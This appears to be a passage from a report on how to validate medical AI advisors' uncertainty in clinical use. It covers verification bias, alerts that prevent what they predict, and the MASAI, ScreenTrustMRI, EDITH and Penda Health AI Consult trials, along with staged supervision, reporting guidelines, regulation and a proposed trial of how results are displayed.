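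The derivations hold in any field, but using them to train a model takes data. Developers can have a math model attempt thousands of problems and check its answers immediately. Data for a screening model is harder to get, because few of the women screened have cancer and it may take years to find out which of the women the model cleared had it.

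## How can such behavior be validated in clinical use?

A clinic that installs a system like TRUST needs to know what happens when radiologists see its output and women have biopsies because of it. Researchers usually study this in stages, because later stages cost more and expose patients to the system's mistakes.

| Stage | What researchers do | What it can show about uncertainty | What it leaves open |
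|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the AI on old cases with known outcomes | Whether its probabilities were calibrated and its abstentions fell on the right cases | Whether today's patients are similar, and how people would respond |
| Silent running | Run it on current patients but show nobody the output | Whether calibration and abstention rates hold up locally | How people would respond |
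| Reader study | Show the output to clinicians who work through prepared cases | Whether a score, color or deferral changes their decisions | Whether they would decide the same way at work |
| Randomized trial | Let chance decide which patients or clinicians get the AI | Whether patients do better | Which part of the system made the difference, unless the trial varies it |
| Monitoring after release | Track alerts, follow-ups and outcomes in routine care | Whether performance drifts | What would have happened without the AI |

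Silent running takes little effort compared with the harm it can prevent. In London, it exposed a cutoff that would have recalled more than 11% of women, before any letters were sent. It also provides the last measurement of calibration that clinicians' actions haven't affected, because once they act on a prediction, they change the outcome it is compared with.

### Misses that nobody looks for

In the running example, the clinic recalls the 452 flagged women and finds 54 cancers. It sends the other 9,548 women home and misses the six cancers among them. If the clinic judges the AI only by biopsy results, the AI's sensitivity seems to be 100%, but it is actually 90%, because the AI caught 54 of 60 cancers. Statisticians call this verification bias. Waiting for the missed cancers to cause symptoms only partly corrects it. If three of the six do so within two years, the apparent sensitivity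 is still 95%.

The bias affects low probabilities too. With no known cancers among the unflagged women, a reported risk of 0.01% would look more accurate than the correct 0.06%.

Following every woman through a cancer registry for several years helps a great deal in finding cancers the AI missed. Such follow-up explains why Google's mammography AI flagged 91% of cancers by one count and 54% by another. A clinic that wants a quicker answer can give some unflagged women the definitive test, here an MRI scan. A simple random sample is inefficient, since 1,000 extra scans would be expected to find fewer than one of the six cancers. A better method is to take the 1,000 unflagged women with the highest scores and scan a random half of them, along with a random one in 20 of the rest. To estimate the total number of missed cancers, the clinic then counts each cancer found in the first group as two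 and each in the second as 20. This takes about 930 scans and should find more of the missed cancers, provided that women with higher scores are more likely to have cancer.

Advice from a language model is easier to verify, because a doctor can examine every patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that did this at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics evaluated and treated the same patients, and compared the plans without knowing which came after the feedback. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions. This design is as likely to reveal a mistake that the model fails to mention as one that it points out.

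### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital's AI correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of sudden deterioration, so 200 of them would deteriorate with ordinary care. Nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases. Because only 100 patients deteriorate, the AI seems to have overstated the risk twofold, and it would look even less accurate if the treatment had worked better. It also seems to have raised 900 false alarms, although 100 of those alerts led nurses to prevent a deterioration.

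An analyst who trusts these figures can harm patients. If the hospital "corrects" the 20% to 10% and its alert threshold is 15%, the alerts and the extra care they trigger stop, and 200 patients deteriorate again.

Alerts can also confirm themselves, as COMPOSER's might have done by prompting the orders that help to define sepsis.

To see how good the predictions are, the hospital needs some patients whose scores nobody acts on. Before launch, it can get them by running the system silently. After launch, it would have to withhold some alerts at random, which is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives. This problem is smaller in breast screening, since a biopsy doesn't stop a cancer from being counted, but it still arises when an AI score triggers extra screening.

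### MASAI and the choice between one reader and two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the most complete test so far of an AI advisor in screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, as usual.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how radiologists used Transpara, software that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Its developers had set the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of all mammograms. A 10 therefore meant "among the most suspicious tenth", not a particular chance of cancer. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists always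 saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after a first look without them. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

The scores separated women remarkably well, as the figures for the first 40,000 women in the AI group show.

| AI score | Mammograms | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 mammograms |
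|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, below the top 1% | 2,385 | Two | 72 | 30 |
| 10, flagged as the top 1% | 490 | Two | 136 | 278 |

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to sway the radiologists. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms if they knew a scan was low-risk and miss less if they knew it was high-risk. They told the radiologists to recall every woman with a score in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women in that group (39%), and 72% of those recalled had cancer. Only later follow-up could reveal any cancers among the other 301.

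The next table gives the results for the whole trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) provides the screening figures, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) provides the two-year follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
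|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading, found 29% more cancers and raised almost exactly as many false alarms. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the false-positive rates as 1.5% and 1.4%, but almost all of that difference comes from rounding.

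ecancer describes a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which the trial did not establish. The researchers designed it to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, because the upper end is below 20%. If each group had had 88 interval cancers, the upper end would have been about 34% and the trial would have missed its target. Researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group to have a good chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

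Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. The next mammogram might have caught many of them at a larger size, which would make finding them early worthwhile. Others may be overdiagnosed. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without it, though there was no increase in low-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless. The rise in sensitivity doesn't rule out overdiagnosis, since overdiagnosed cancers raise it too. If the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

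MASAI changed the number of readers, the score on the screen and the marks on the image all at once, so its results can't show whether giving radiologists the score helped. The trial also used one reading center, one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists. The team plans to keep the mammograms so that it can run later versions of the software on them and compare the results with known outcomes, which would be a quick check on every update.

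### When an AI doubts a normal mammogram

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, tested software that in effect estimates how far to trust a normal result. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software, AISmartDensity, combines three scores: the woman's underlying risk of cancer, how hard her mammogram is to read, and signs of cancer that radiologists may have missed. Women with a high total are invited to have an MRI scan.

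*AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) reports that the software scored 59,810 women with normal mammograms and rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial, and the researchers randomly chose about half for an MRI. *The Lancet* published the main results on November 30, 2026. The researchers counted an "early detection failure" if a woman had an interval cancer, an invasive tumor larger than 15 mm, or cancer in the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that over 27 months this happened to 26.1 per 1,000 women without the MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. In a trial of this size, those rates amount to about 17 women without the MRI and about three with it.

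Salim and colleagues' interim results show how much follow-up the MRI scans led to. Radiologists flagged 95 of the 559 women scanned and took biopsies from 71, finding cancer in 36 and benign tissue in 35. The other 24 flagged women were due further MRI scans, some as late as two years after the first. Per 1,000 MRI scans, there were 64 cancers, 63 benign biopsies and 43 women awaiting further scans. About one benign biopsy per cancer is a very good rate by the standards of a 2% threshold. An earlier trial that chose women by breast density alone found only 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans.

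The trade-off is less favorable than that ratio suggests. MRI found 64 cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 21 failures per 1,000, so some of the other cancers might have done no harm for years, or ever. The definition of failure also slightly favors the MRI group. About a quarter of the tumors that MRI found measured 17 mm or more, which is more tumors than there were failures in that group, so the researchers apparently didn't count large tumors found by MRI as failures. Most of the reduction in failures, though, came from interval cancers, which fell by 19.4 per 1,000 women and don't depend on how large tumors are counted.

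In this group, seven of the 54 MRI findings that radiologists called "probably benign" were cancer. That is 13%, whereas on a mammogram the category should mean at most a 2% chance of cancer. Salim and colleagues note that the category's meaning is less settled for MRI, but a woman told that her finding was "probably benign" would have had no way of knowing that.

The trial also shows how effective follow-up can make a good prediction look poor. Women with low AI scores had a failure rate of just under 3 per 1,000, according to Gudmundsson. Among high-score women who got MRI scans, the rate was about 5 per 1,000. From those two figures alone, an analyst would conclude that the score barely separates high risk from low. But half the high-score women had been randomly assigned to no MRI, so the researchers could see that the rate without it was 26 per 1,000.

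Only 34% of the invited women took part, and all the mammograms came from one make of scanner. The software is still a research tool without regulatory approval. The researchers say they need longer follow-up to find out whether the MRI scans prevent deaths.

### EDITH and the timing of the AI's verdict

A much larger trial, called EDITH, has begun in the UK. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will invite nearly 700,000 women, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the cost at £10 million over three years. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centers. Each center uses one AI product, assigned at random, and on each clinic day chance decides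 how the center reads its mammograms:

- Two people read every mammogram, as now.
- One person reads the mammogram, and then the AI takes the place of the second reader and looks for cancers that the first one missed.
- The AI goes first. One person reads the mammograms it rates as low-risk and two read those it rates as high-risk, and they know its rating.

If the readers disagree, a third expert or a panel decides. When the AI reads first and rates the likelihood of cancer as very high, the case always goes to that expert or panel, so a single reader can't dismiss it. This may prevent some dismissals like those in Stockholm, where radiologists recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

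The design comes close to testing when people should see an AI's rating. Seeing "low" might make a lone reader less careful, which can't happen to a reader who hasn't seen the rating. But the two AI methods also differ in how many people read the scan, so either the timing or the number of readers could explain a difference in missed cancers.

EDITH's main targets are to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and to cause no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. The first analysis will come before anyone can count interval cancers, so it will measure only the cancers each method found. A method could reach both targets by finding more slow-growing tumors while missing as many aggressive ones as before. The final analysis, after at least three years of follow-up or a second round of screening, should show whether that happened. The researchers will also run the competing AI products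 on the trial's mammograms to see which works best with each make of scanner.

### Red, yellow and green alerts in Kenya

The best clinical evidence on language models comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years instead of completing a medical degree. A tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' electronic notes in the background, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

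*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains the display. A green check mark means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, and the officer may open or ignore it. A red alert pops up over the record, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing. Red means a "high probability or severity of harm", so the color combines how likely a mistake is with how much it matters, much as an action threshold does.

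The developers set the thresholds without calculating them, by putting examples of each color in the model's instructions and then watching how clinicians reacted. Missing vital signs always triggered red. At first, so did many gaps in the patient's history, but the developers relaxed that rule because following it would have changed the clinics' routine too much. What counted as red therefore depended partly on what busy staff would tolerate. Even then, 45% of visits produced a red alert early in Korom and colleagues' study and 35% by the end. Penda and OpenAI staff ran the study, which compared 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

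Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in a randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and analyzed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

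Oddly, the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions. The groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages are misleading. The adjustment is reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance is weak evidence.

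Reviewers who didn't treat the patients rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet the officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought their response was justified in just 28%. A red alert that appears in more than a third of visits may stop feeling urgent, and closing a pop-up takes less effort than changing a plan.

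This review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often a green check mark appeared beside a dangerous plan. Independent reviewers found no sign that the tool had caused any of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths during the trial.

Because 98% of patients in each group recovered without treatment failure, the tool had little room to improve outcomes. Epocrates estimates that detecting a modest improvement in such clinics would require more than 100,000 patients. The trial compared colored alerts with no alerts, so it doesn't show whether officers would have responded better to fewer red alerts or to a stated probability.

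### Loosening supervision in stages

Another safeguard is to supervise an AI closely at first and reduce supervision as it proves reliable. In Utah's 2026 pilot of AI prescription renewals, physicians review the first renewals. A scheme of this kind could have a physician approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

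The number of patients limits what each step can prove. If reviewers find no serious errors in 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. A limit of 0.6% may be good enough for advice about a mild skin cream, which rarely does lasting harm. It would be far too high for an AI that clears mammograms on its own, since the AI in the running example misses a cancer in only 0.06% of the women it clears. To rule out a rate above 0.06%, reviewers would need to find no cancers in nearly 5,000 cleared women, each of whom would need a definitive test or years of follow-up.

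Staged supervision works best if reviewers also look at the patients the AI gave nothing. Someone whose blood pressure drug runs out may be harmed if the software refuses a renewal without telling them to see a doctor.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Medical journals ask researchers to follow a reporting guideline suited to their type of study. Several guidelines cover AI, including the four below.

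| Guideline | Type of study | What it asks researchers to report about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of a prediction model | Whether the output is a probability or a category, how they chose any threshold, and performance with confidence intervals, including calibration |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | The cutoffs and the reasons for them, and how they handled indeterminate results |
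| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Small early studies in live care | How users saw the output, and when and why they departed from it |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomized trials | What the AI outputs, how that fed into decisions, and any analysis of its errors |

The question about indeterminate results matters most for systems that abstain. An AI that declines the hardest fifth of cases can look very accurate if researchers leave those cases out. MASAI avoided this by keeping the 306 women whose mammograms the software couldn't score in the AI group's results, and EDITH plans to do the same. But the guidelines only govern how researchers describe a study. A paper can satisfy all four guidelines even if the product is badly calibrated and never flags uncertain outputs.

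Regulators don't generally require a product to state its uncertainty about each patient. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration treats software that analyzes medical images as a device and reviews evidence of its accuracy. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and for different groups of patients. These intervals describe uncertainty about the product's average accuracy, not about its reading of an individual patient's scan. Some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation. Such a review can help them check a drug-dosing rule, but it is hard to see how they could check a language model's estimate this way.

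The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy and give users the information they need to interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias and override the system. The Act doesn't prescribe calibrated probabilities or an option for the system to abstain. These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

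### A trial of the display itself

No trial appears to have randomized how an AI advisor conveys its uncertainty and then measured what happened to patients. MASAI and the Kenyan trial compared using an AI with not using one. Jabbour and colleagues randomized the display, but their clinicians worked from case vignettes instead of treating real patients. The Utrecht study of nausea after surgery came closest, but it randomized only whether physicians saw a probability, not whether they also received advice.

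A national screening program that already uses AI could run the missing trial. Every center would use the same software, with the same cutoffs and the same rule for sending unfamiliar scans to two radiologists. Only the display would differ:

1. Marks on suspicious areas and nothing else, which is common practice now.
2. The same marks, plus a calibrated probability of cancer on every scan, including unmarked ones.
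3. The marks and the probability, plus a recommendation based on the program's published threshold.

Each center would use all three displays in random order, for several months at a time, so that differences between centers don't distort the comparison. Before that, it would run the software without showing clinicians the output, to check that the probabilities are accurate on images from its own scanners. Otherwise, researchers might attribute a bad result to the display when the probability was wrong.

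The trial needs one main endpoint for each kind of harm. Benign biopsies within six months would measure the harm of false alarms. Interval cancers before the next screen would measure the harm of misses, and researchers would use a cancer registry to count them among all women, flagged or not. Before the trial starts, the program should also publish how many extra benign biopsies it would accept to avoid one missed cancer. If that number were 49, a display that prevented one interval cancer per 10,000 women would be worthwhile even if it led to 40 more benign biopsies. Overdiagnosis would need its own check, such as the number of low-grade in situ cancers found with each display.

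Missed cancers determine how large the trial has to be. If further imaging clears most false alarms and about 53 of every 10,000 women have a benign biopsy, 66,000 women per display would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in benign biopsies. Ruling out a 20% rise in interval cancers at the Swedish rate would take about 270,000 women per display, or 800,000 in all, and somewhat more to allow for differences between centers. Researchers could enroll fewer women if they also counted tumors found at the next screen that were large or had spread to the lymph nodes, as ScreenTrustMRI did.

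The same trial could test the letter that recalled women receive. The program would randomly send them either its usual letter or one that gives their chance of cancer as a count out of 100. A few days later, researchers would ask a sample of the women how likely they think they are to have cancer. The researchers would also record who comes for the extra imaging, who chooses to wait, and who returns for the next routine screen. If about 75% of women normally return, 7,100 women per letter, or 14,200 in total, would be enough to detect a rise to 77%. A trial of 800,000 women would recall about 16,000 even at Sweden's low rate of 2%.
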